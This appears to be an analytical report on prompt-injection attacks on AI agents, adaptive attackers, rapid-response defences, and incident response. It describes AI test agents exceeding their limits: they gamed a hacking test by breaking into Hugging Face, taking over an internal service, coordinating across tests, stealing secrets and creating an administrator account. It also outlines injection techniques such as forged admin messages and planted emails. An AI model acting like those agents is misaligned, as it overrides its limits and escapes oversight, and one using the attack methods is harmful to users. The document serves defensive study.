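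OpenAI's perfect score against recorded human attacks and this 20 per cent could both be correct. OpenAI used only attacks that reach the model through function calls, the commands it uses to operate other software, and the two companies may have run or graded the models differently. The perfect score could also be luck. If attempts are independent, a 20 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts corresponds to about 1.5 per cent per attempt. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts 95 recorded attacks in the competition's public release. A model that falls for 1.5 per cent of attacks would have about a one-in-four chance of resisting every attack in a set of that size.

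Ambiguous scenarios probably don't explain most of Sol's failures, since Opus 5 failed only a tenth as often on the same benchmark. Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than attacks written by people. But GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red. If that training had already produced most of the benefit against human attacks, comparing Sol with GPT-5.5 wouldn't show it.

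### Attackers' practice transfers too

In the vending-machine test, GPT-Red practiced in a simulation and then successfully attacked a real system. An agent built by the company Andon Labs runs the machine, talking to customers on the messaging service Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red's message contained forged data that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

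The test covered only one system, so it doesn't show how often such attacks transfer. Still, attackers have an easier task than a network-defence agent, because they can often send another message if the first one fails.

Attackers can also use what they learn from one target against the next. In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios and could apply what it learned in one scenario to the others. GPT-5.5, with the same tools, matched GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but stopped making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-Red continued to find working attacks.

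*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an attacker that keeps a written record of its past attacks. After a round of attacks, a language model sorts the successes and failures into files. Each file describes one strategy, the models and tasks it suits, some examples and the conditions in which it failed. For a new task, PIMiner picks the most relevant files, writes an attack and revises it up to about ten times. It can use the files against a new target immediately because it doesn't need to retrain a model.

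After practising on other tasks, PIMiner succeeded in 13 of 21 competition scenarios against GPT-5.1 and in 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are now well out of date, but the method would let one attacker build on another's discoveries, since anyone who obtains PIMiner's files can start where it stopped.

Damianakis and Psounis tested another attacker, Climbing the Hill, which learns by attacking increasingly resistant models. They ran it against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that wasn't among its training targets. Its first attempt succeeded in 42.6 per cent of the scenarios in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 10.4 per cent for a fixed template. What the attacker learned in training clearly carried over to a new target, at least one with moderate defences.

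### Adaptive attacks on current models

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had looked strong in their designers' tests. This is a good reason not to rely on a developer's first results. SecAlign, the training method described earlier, had also done well against attacks stronger than those in its training, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor. Nasr, who led the work on the 12 defences, is now one of GPT-Red's developers.

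Some current models hold up much better. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 scenarios with several adaptive attackers, including their own, AutoPI. AutoPI works through a list of 132 ways to phrase an injection, such as a fake error message, an appeal to authority or an instruction in French. When an attempt fails, a language model comments on what went wrong, and AutoPI then rewrites the attempt.

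The fixed template succeeded in 4 of the 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill in 5 each, and AutoPI in 6. AutoPI always tries the template first, so the rest of its roughly 44,500 attempts added only two scenarios. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues' attacks had success rates of 95 per cent or more against at least four defences.

The studies used different attackers and different numbers of attempts, so the comparison isn't exact. AutoPI also relies on a mid-sized open model to write its attacks, and a stronger model might write better ones. The results are still evidence that some defences hold when attackers adapt. The lessons that greatly improved Climbing the Hill's results against Qwen made almost no difference against Haiku 5.5.

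But a low success rate can also mean that the attackers missed a technique. Against Qwen, Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, yet its successful attacks used only 21 of 34 known techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31. More than 99 per cent of those successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who tested a model only with Climbing the Hill would learn very little about how it handles some other techniques, such as instructions disguised as fiction.

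Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives every attack of type c. If C is the set of all types and S contains only the types in the test, then

min_{c∈S} R_c ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c

The worst result among the attacks tested can't be worse than the worst result among all attacks. Leaving out a type of attack can therefore make a model look safer than it is, but never less safe.

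In Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario failed in 60 per cent of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, planting text that looks like a new turn in the conversation, it failed in only 36 per cent. The unrestricted attacker could have used this technique too, but evidently didn't make full use of it.

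Training on too few types of attack can make a model more vulnerable to other types. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis describe, researchers added attacks based on only two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Anthropic had a similar problem with early versions of Claude Opus 5.5. As they learned to recognise injections in tool output, they became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted, which tests of tool output alone would have missed.

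Anthropic's earlier results show that a good score can quickly become outdated. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of single attempts in coding, or 2.09 per cent with additional safeguards. Opus 4.8 may have been weaker in this respect, but the attacker may also have become stronger or the scenarios harder.

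By the 200th attempt, attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 in computer use was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and still 57.1 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat. These rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Against Opus 5, the attacker broke only one scenario out of 14, a large improvement if the conditions were the same.

Outside testers can miss weaknesses too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a different model that Gray Swan also tested with Shade, warns that Shade had trained against Claude models. Its attacks may therefore work better on Claude than on other models. If so, a low success rate against Claude is stronger evidence of robustness than the same rate against a competitor's model.

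### Is scale closing the gap?

Good evidence supports the view that larger-scale training will solve most of the problem. OpenAI's successive models have become steadily harder for GPT-Red to attack. Opus 5 more than halved Opus 4.8's failure rate on human-written attacks, and outsiders had little success attacking Haiku 5.5. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke involved little or no training, so their failure is weak evidence about a model trained against an attacker as strong as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also expect each stronger defender to help train a stronger attacker, which can then improve the next defender.

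The opposing view is that attackers win because they move last. Once a developer releases a model, attackers can study it for months, and they need to find only one method that the developer missed. The nearly identical scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support this view, as does the success of a single technique against Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

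Both sides can accept that training protects models against attacks similar to those they have practised on. They disagree about whether it also makes new kinds of attack harder to find. The best test would be to give independent attackers the same time and budget against each new release, and record how much work they need for their first success. If greater scale is making new attacks harder to find, that work should increase with each release for outsiders as well as for GPT-Red. If attackers who can adapt to a finished model keep their advantage, the work will increase for GPT-Red but stay about the same for outsiders.

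The existing figures are mixed. If attempts are independent, the outside benchmark implies that about one attack in 65 worked against GPT-5.5 and one in 68 against GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders needed barely more attempts per success. For Anthropic's models, the success rate fell from one attempt in 200 against Opus 4.8 to one in 500 against Opus 5. But these were recorded attacks, so the results don't measure how long people would need to find new ones.

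A developer could run a more controlled experiment by removing one type of attack from training, such as fake conversation turns, and training several copies of a model, each with more computing than the last. If resistance to the missing type rises with the amount of training, the model is learning something general from the extra training. If it levels off while resistance to the practised types keeps improving, more of the same training won't make the model as resistant to the missing type as it is to the others.

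Companies could also test each other's models. OpenAI has good reasons not to release GPT-Red, but it could run it against Claude while Anthropic runs its own attackers against GPT-6 Astra. If each model resisted the other company's attacker about as well as its own company's, the published scores would be much more convincing. A model that did far worse against the unfamiliar attacker would have learned mainly how to beat the one it trained with.

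## How quickly can a defence learn from a new attack?

Since nobody can train a model on every attack in advance, developers also try to notice new attacks early and repair the defence before the attacks are widely copied. In the first controlled test of this approach, a filter given one example of each attack strategy then blocked nearly all attacks of the same type. But somebody has to notice the attack first, and developers have published very little about how long it takes to notice an attack and repair the defence.

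### From the first report to the release

Suppose a company's email assistant reads an injected message and forwards confidential files to a stranger. The developer's response has six steps:

1. Detect the attack. A user may complain, a researcher may report it for a reward, or a monitoring program may flag it.
2. Reproduce it safely, on a copy of the assistant with invented files.
3. Generate variants, so that the repair covers more than one wording.
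4. Change the defence.
5. Check that the assistant still resists older attacks and still does its ordinary work.
6. Release the new version.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes most of this cycle for the Gemini assistant in Gmail and Docs. Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check whether they already know it, record its technique and the harm it does, and assign it to someone. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives an example of a safe reproduction. After a conversation containing sensitive information, the user asks the assistant to summarise the latest email, which the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends that information to the attacker's address. Because this rule is clear, a program can grade thousands of variants.

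Google generates the variants automatically and keeps some out of training to use in tests. It then attacks the assistant with and without the new defence, using the same test material, to measure the defence's effect. Programs can therefore carry out most of steps 3 to 5. People must still decide whether a report describes a real attack, whether the variants make sense, and whether the repair is good enough to release.

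The checks take time, but skipping them can lead to many more refused requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's jailbreak filters refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. A rushed fix that doubled this rate would refuse another 3,800 requests in every million.

### Filters, weights, permissions and procedures

The developer can change the model itself or something around it. The times in this table are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish theirs.

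| What changes | Time needed | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Minutes to hours | Blocks a harmful action, however the attacker words the request | Harm through actions that are still allowed |
| Filter | Hours to days | Stops the known attack and close variants | Attacks that look different |
| Model's weights | Days to months | Helps the model ignore the attack wherever it appears | Unfamiliar attacks, and every attack until the release |
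| Written procedure | An hour to write, weeks to practise | Helps staff contain the damage sooner | The weakness itself |

Changing permissions is usually the quickest fix. The developer could make the assistant ask the user before it sends a file outside the company, which would also interrupt future attacks that try to send files. An attacker could still make the assistant delete files or write a misleading summary. Users who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them.

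Google can make what Gavish calls "point fixes" by changing a setting or blocking a particular pattern of text. These take effect faster than retraining, but an attacker can often get around a blocked pattern by rewording the message.

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks text before the main model acts on it. It takes much less compute to retrain than the main model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main model's safety training often lags months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. But "forward the files to Anna" may be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who wrote it. A filter given only the text can't tell which it is, but a well-trained model that is also given the user's task might.

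With a written procedure, the night shift can know who may switch the assistant off, and analysts can know to check what the assistant read just before it forwarded the files. The developer can combine all four repairs by restricting the assistant first, then adding a filter, and lifting the restriction once a retrained model has passed its tests.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence can learn from a few attacks. The defence was given 1, 5 or 25 successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies, such as writing the forbidden request in code.

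A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks. Each time, it summarised how an example worked and applied the same method to a different harmful request. Some attempts went wrong. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A filter trained on many such mistakes may start blocking harmless questions.

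Peng and colleagues tried five repairs:

- retraining a filter on the examples and variants
- blocking patterns of text
- training a simple classifier on a numerical summary of each message
- showing the filter the five most similar known attacks alongside each new message
- adding a safety reminder to the user's message

The retrained filter did best. After retraining on one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6 per cent when they used the same versions of the strategies, and by 93.6 per cent when they used unseen versions. If 500 out of 1,000 attacks had worked before, about 2 would work afterwards with the same versions, or about 32 with unseen versions.

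The unseen versions were similar to the examples, although the paper calls them "out-of-distribution". For the strategy that encodes text, the examples replaced letters with other letters or numbers, and the unseen version used Morse code. This is near transfer, and the experiment didn't test whether the filter could stop a completely different strategy.

The filter needed the variants to work well. When it trained only on repeated copies of the single example, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3 per cent after 1,000 attempts at writing variants. Blocking text patterns also worked well against the same versions, but lost much more of its effect than the filter did against unseen ones.

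The retrained filter refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before. It may have had an advantage, because the ordinary requests used to train and test it came from the same collection.

Despite the paper's title, Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a defence needs, not how many hours it takes to repair. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful output can do serious damage. This is a problem for assistants with access to private data, because an attacker may need to steal a password only once.

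### Retraining a filter every week

To study a longer period, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They simulated most of the jailbreak traffic, based on how popular each attack was on a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. A filter trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2 per cent of attacks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 per cent.

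Another filter was retrained every week on that week's messages, using its own judgements as the correct labels. With the filters set to block one harmless request in 1,000, it caught 99.7 per cent of attacks, compared with 95.8 per cent for the filter trained only once. Using human judgements instead did not improve the result further. The method worked because most jailbreaks changed slowly, so the filter could recognise each week's attacks and learn from their small differences.

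Retraining the filter on its own labels doesn't work when attacks change suddenly. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods that were absent from the data. The filter caught only 10 per cent of the attacks that produced harmful answers with one method, and 14 per cent with the other. It would label the rest as harmless, and the next round of retraining could teach it to keep letting them through.

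To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests what a message does. If a message gets a harmful answer, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It raises an alarm if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm. The monitor caught 51 per cent of the attacks from one method and 79 per cent from the other. It also flagged about 1 per cent of harmless messages, so they suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain filters automatically.

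Prompt injections are harder to detect this way, because their results can look like ordinary work. Sending an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it sent. In the public competition described earlier, thousands of attacks succeeded without the model's final answer revealing them, so a real user would have had nothing to report.

### How OpenAI hardened its Atlas browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI described a repair to the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, made after the company's own automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections. In one demonstration, the attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, sends the resignation letter and never writes the reply.

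OpenAI trained a new version of the model, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI can use records of successful attacks to find where to improve the monitoring or the safety instructions the model receives. When it sees real attackers using a technique, it can imitate it and repeat the same process.

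The company still advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to read confirmation requests carefully. These measures limit the damage from attacks that the training missed.

OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop", but it doesn't say how long the repair took or how often the attacks worked before and after. An internal search will also miss some attacks. Fortune (2025) reported that within days of the browser's launch in October, people were sharing injections that worked on it, including one that used hidden "copy to clipboard" actions.

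Other developers also rely on outsiders to find attacks. Anthropic combines rewards for researchers, after-the-fact monitoring and threat intelligence to find jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. American and British government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked on many requests, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

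*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate. In its proposed test, the developer repairs the system every 24 hours, or sooner if the red team has already got as many harmful answers as a criminal could use in a day. Without the second rule, the test could exaggerate the danger, because a red team can work through a long list of prepared requests while a criminal needs time to act on each answer.

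### When an attack spreads faster than the repair

Even 24 hours can be too long. Suppose someone posts a working injection on a forum, and the total number of successful attacks doubles every six hours. After t hours, the total is

N(t) = 2^(t/6)

| Hour | What the developer does | Successful attacks by then, if nothing stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because it doesn't know about the attack | 1 |
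| 24 | Receives the first report | 16 |
| 30 | Reproduces the attack | 32 |
| 36 | Makes the assistant ask before sending files | 64 |
| 48 | Releases a retrained filter | 256 |

The attack succeeds 64 times if the new permission stops it, and 256 times if the developer waits for the filter. Retraining the model's weights might take two weeks, and by then the attackers would probably have reached everyone they could.

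Detecting the attack after 12 hours instead of 24 would bring every later step forward by 12 hours, so the new permission would stop the attack after 16 successes. Halving the six hours between reproducing the attack and changing the permission would reduce the number of successes only to about 45. Saving an hour has the same effect at any step, but detection takes the longest in this example, so it has the most time to save.

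Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured how players copy attacks and repair defences in Tensor Trust, an online game. Players write instructions for a language model that guards a pretend bank account, and try to break into other players' accounts. They can read every attack on their own account. Within a week of an attack breaking their defence, players used it against someone else in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent for similar attacks they hadn't received. Of the reuse within two weeks, 81 per cent happened on the first day.

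Players returned within a week after only 27 per cent of successful attacks on their defences. When they did return, they were more likely to repair the defence than to reuse the attack. They changed the defence within an hour in 32 per cent of these cases and within a day in 62 per cent. They used the attack or a near-copy against someone else within an hour in 15 per cent and within a day in 37 per cent. Across all successful attacks, players changed the defence within a day in only 17 per cent of cases.

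Tensor Trust rewards players for attacking each other, so office workers would be much less likely than players to reuse an attack they received. But the study shows that a report can help attackers as well as defenders. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe an attack's technique without giving its full text. The developer would still need the full text to reproduce the attack.

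### How a repair can go wrong

A repair may be too specific to the original attack. After Tensor Trust players changed their defences, the success rate of the exact text that had beaten them fell by 47 percentage points more than it did against other players. The difference was about 25 points for near-copies and about 17 for a looser group of similar texts. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the repairs worked less well against wording further from the original.

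*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends counting every request on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. Three variants that each succeed on 30 of 100 requests could together succeed on anywhere from 30 to 90. A developer who repairs and retests against only one variant could miss as many as 60 requests on which the other two still succeed.

Attackers can also adapt to the repair. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks had higher success rates against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to prepare for this that is much like self-play, in which the attacking model learns from its failures.

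False reports could also corrupt a filter that learns from them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that tampering with about 1 per cent of a filter's training data could make it miss attacks or block harmless requests chosen by the attacker. Developers should therefore treat reported attacks as untrusted and test each retrained filter on data that no outsider supplied.

Retraining can also weaken protection against older attacks, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of old attacks but none of a new kind, which makes up a fifth of all attacks. After retraining, it catches 95 per cent of the new attacks and 90 per cent of the old ones. Its overall detection rate rises from 79 to 91 per cent, but old attacks get through ten times as often. The developer will notice this only by testing old and new attacks separately.

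*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes two common ways to reduce forgetting: updating only some of the model's weights, or limiting how much the most important ones change. Developers can also keep old examples in the training data, as Piet and colleagues did. When they retrained their filter on only the half of the data it was least sure about, its detection rate fell from 99.8 to 97.8 per cent, with 1 per cent of harmless requests blocked in both cases. The filter that never retrained caught 98 per cent, so the weekly updates no longer helped. Keeping all the data avoids this loss, but the training data and the time each update takes grow every week.

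## What have real attacks on AI systems shown about preparation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The defenders had no advance notice. Software at each company detected the agents, but either the alert did not reach the staff on call or they received it and did not stop the attack. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack nor OpenAI's technical report on it mentions an earlier exercise for such an event.

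### Attacks by AI and attacks on AI

The AI agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and they worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents got into Hugging Face by using leaked passwords and flaws in conventional software, and they didn't have to trick a language model.

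In prompt injection, by contrast, a person usually attacks and the language model is the target, so defending against it takes different training. Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions would not have protected Hugging Face's servers. Their defenders needed ordinary incident response skills, but had to use them unusually quickly.

### The weekend at Hugging Face

The table lists the main events. The times come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length.

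| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a hacking test. They let it continue. |
| July 5 | A second alert leads OpenAI to shut down an internal service that agents had taken over. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server. |
| July 13, 14:14 | Agents carry out their last recorded action. |
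| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A third alert reaches OpenAI. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | The two companies find that they are probably investigating the same attack. |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped link several signals and flag the break-in, but the alert didn't page anyone. *The agent was cheating on a test*, the security company Anzenna's reading of Hugging Face's later timeline, says the system never raised the alert's priority, which cost the team response time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says instead that the signals were never linked while the attack was running. Hugging Face's first disclosure fits Anzenna's version better,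 because it credits the linked signals with revealing the attack and lists among its repairs that a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents had access for almost 58 hours, from Saturday morning to Monday afternoon. As Anzenna points out, Hugging Face doesn't say when the first clear signal appeared, so outsiders can't work out how much of that time came after detection. Even a short delay could have let the agents gain much more access, because they went from running commands on one server to administrator access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

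Hugging Face cut the agents' network access, closed the two flaws they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It was hard to tell which ones to replace because the agents had encoded much of their data. The first automated search of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets the team eventually recovered. A company that stopped there would have declared the attack over while the attacker still held working keys. Hugging Face had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

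The investigation depended partly on luck. While stopping the attack, the team recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. Victims rarely get an attacker's logs, but a red team can provide its own after any exercise.

The team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers, and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns teams not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

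A tabletop exercise would probably miss this problem, and a cyber range could miss it too if its logs contained nothing that would trigger a safety filter. To find it, a team would have to enter commands from a real attack into its usual tools.

### Familiar weaknesses, unfamiliar volume

Hugging Face believes that a capable person could have found and used the same weaknesses. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian posted extracts from the company's timeline on a discussion site. According to these extracts, the attack was new in the volume of its actions. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of them. Most led nowhere, and the few that worked were hard to spot among the failures.

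By noze's count, 7,677 of those actions occurred on July 11, more than five a minute. If each had raised an alert, an analyst checking 12 an hour would have needed 640 hours to review them all. The actual number of alerts isn't public and was probably much lower, since some of the actions took place on other companies' systems.

The team at Hugging Face replaced keys and rebuilt machines, which are standard repairs, but it had to set up a new method of analysis to reconstruct the attack. This is roughly what the theory of practice predicts for a new kind of attack, where the repairs are familiar but the diagnosis isn't. It doesn't show that practice made the repairs fast, because nobody knows how much the team had practised.

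### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had two chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On June 27, its monitoring software detected a program scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Staff traced the scan to a hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere may have seemed normal.

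Staff responded more strongly to the July 5 alert. They found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and they took the service offline the same day. They also blocked the method the agents had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that agents in separate tests had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered. When the hacking tests resumed on July 7, OpenAI had repaired the flaw but hadn't dealt with the behaviour that exposed it. Four days later, agents were inside Hugging Face.

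After the third alert, on July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. How long containment took depends on what counts as containment:

- OpenAI began stopping the tests after 5 hours and 34 minutes.
- It deleted the new administrator account after almost 13 hours.
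- It shut down the last known running version of that family of models on July 29, ten days after the alert.

An exercise that stops the clock when someone gives the order to shut a system down would record only the first of these times.

All three alerts came on a weekend, as did the attack on Hugging Face. That may be a coincidence, but a team that rehearses only on weekdays won't learn whether it can reach someone on a weekend who has the authority to stop an experiment.

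OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The technical report dates this inquiry to July 17, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel Hugging Face passwords it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these passwords because its attacker had stolen them.

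For the week before that, Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was, while OpenAI had the records of the agents' actions but hadn't connected them with a break-in that was in the news. This seems close to what Hermelin and colleagues call a fundamental surprise, since OpenAI had first contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim.

### Would the repairs have stopped the attack?

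OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI has since expanded the software that monitors its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Meeting both deadlines on July 19 would have paused the activity by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the stored secrets.

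The rule might not have helped on June 27, when staff investigated and found an explanation. "It's only the hacking test" was true, but the hacking test was itself the reason to worry. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and deciding in advance who can stop an experiment. A tabletop exercise can test these decisions with little effort.

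OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is a reasonable first check, but replaying an attack the company already knew about is the easiest test of whether the monitoring would catch others. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms, which matters a great deal in a laboratory where some agents are allowed to practise hacking. If most pages turn out to be harmless tests, staff may make the same judgement they made on June 27.

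### EchoLeak, a demonstrated attack on an AI assistant

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack on an AI system in the strict sense, but as far as anyone has reported, only researchers carried it out. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that looks up a company's emails and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee an ordinary email, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

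The researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the company finished fixing it in May. The researchers published their findings on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything.

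Outsiders therefore noticed the flaw before any known attack, and Microsoft took about four months to fix it. That time isn't comparable to the hours at OpenAI or Hugging Face, because Microsoft had no attack to contain. Four months may be acceptable while only the researchers and the company know about a flaw, but not once an attack is spreading. The dates don't show whether Microsoft restricted Copilot in the meantime.

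Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is only as good as its own records of what Copilot did, since victims might have noticed nothing.

EchoLeak showed that the assistant was vulnerable, but it couldn't show how well people would respond to a real attack. A security team could test that by using EchoLeak as the scenario for an exercise. The exercise might begin without an alert, when a confidential figure appears in a competitor's offer. The team would then have to work out that an assistant had leaked the figure, which email had caused the leak, and what else the assistant had read.

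### What organisations are rehearsing

Some governments have started to practise for incidents involving AI. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led tabletop exercises in which officials and companies talked through such incidents, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on sharing information about them. Better sharing could have shortened the week in which OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence. But a company shares information about an incident only once it realises it has one, and after the June 27 alert, OpenAI's staff didn't think there was anything they needed to stop.

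The US Army's April 2026 exercise covered AI-driven attacks on networks, the kind Hugging Face faced three months later. Such practice should help defenders handle the speed and volume of these attacks. It is less useful to a team whose own email assistant has followed an outsider's instructions, because the team then has to find out what a language model read and why it acted as it did.

None of these exercises appears in Hugging Face's disclosure or in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI refers to existing red-team work, which looks for weaknesses in its systems, but doesn't mention a drill in which staff practised responding to an alert. Both companies may have held such exercises and seen no reason to mention them.

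### Why incident reports can't settle the question

Even praise for an earlier exercise in a report would be weak evidence that exercises work, because nobody can observe how the same team would have done without it.

Collecting many reports would not solve this problem, because companies seldom publish accounts of attacks they stopped quickly. Suppose 1,000 companies face similar attacks, and 800 of them have rehearsed. If 5 per cent of those 800 suffer a serious break-in, compared with 15 per cent of the other 200, there are 40 break-ins at companies that rehearsed and 30 at companies that didn't. If every victim publishes a report and nobody else does, 57 per cent of the reports come from companies that rehearsed. A reader might conclude that rehearsing is useless, even though the companies that rehearsed had a two-thirds lower risk of a serious break-in.

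The victims also write the reports, so they choose which event times to disclose, and they have customers, lawyers and regulators to think about. OpenAI had advisers from the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings and asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. All three of OpenAI's alerts fall outside those dates, so that review provides little evidence of how well its staff responded to them.

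The July incident is better documented than most because two companies investigated it, one from the attacking side and one from the defending side. Hugging Face could confirm that the passwords OpenAI had found were the ones its attacker had stolen. But it is a single case with an unusual attacker. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and apparently weren't trying to destroy data or demand a ransom. A criminal with the same access for 58 hours could have done far more damage, which might have made the defenders' response look much worse.

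Companies could make their reports more useful by stating when staff last rehearsed a similar attack and how long each step took in that rehearsal. If a team needed 20 minutes to stop a runaway test in an exercise but five and a half hours in a real incident on a Sunday, the difference would be a rare direct measurement of how much of its performance carried over from the exercise to the incident.
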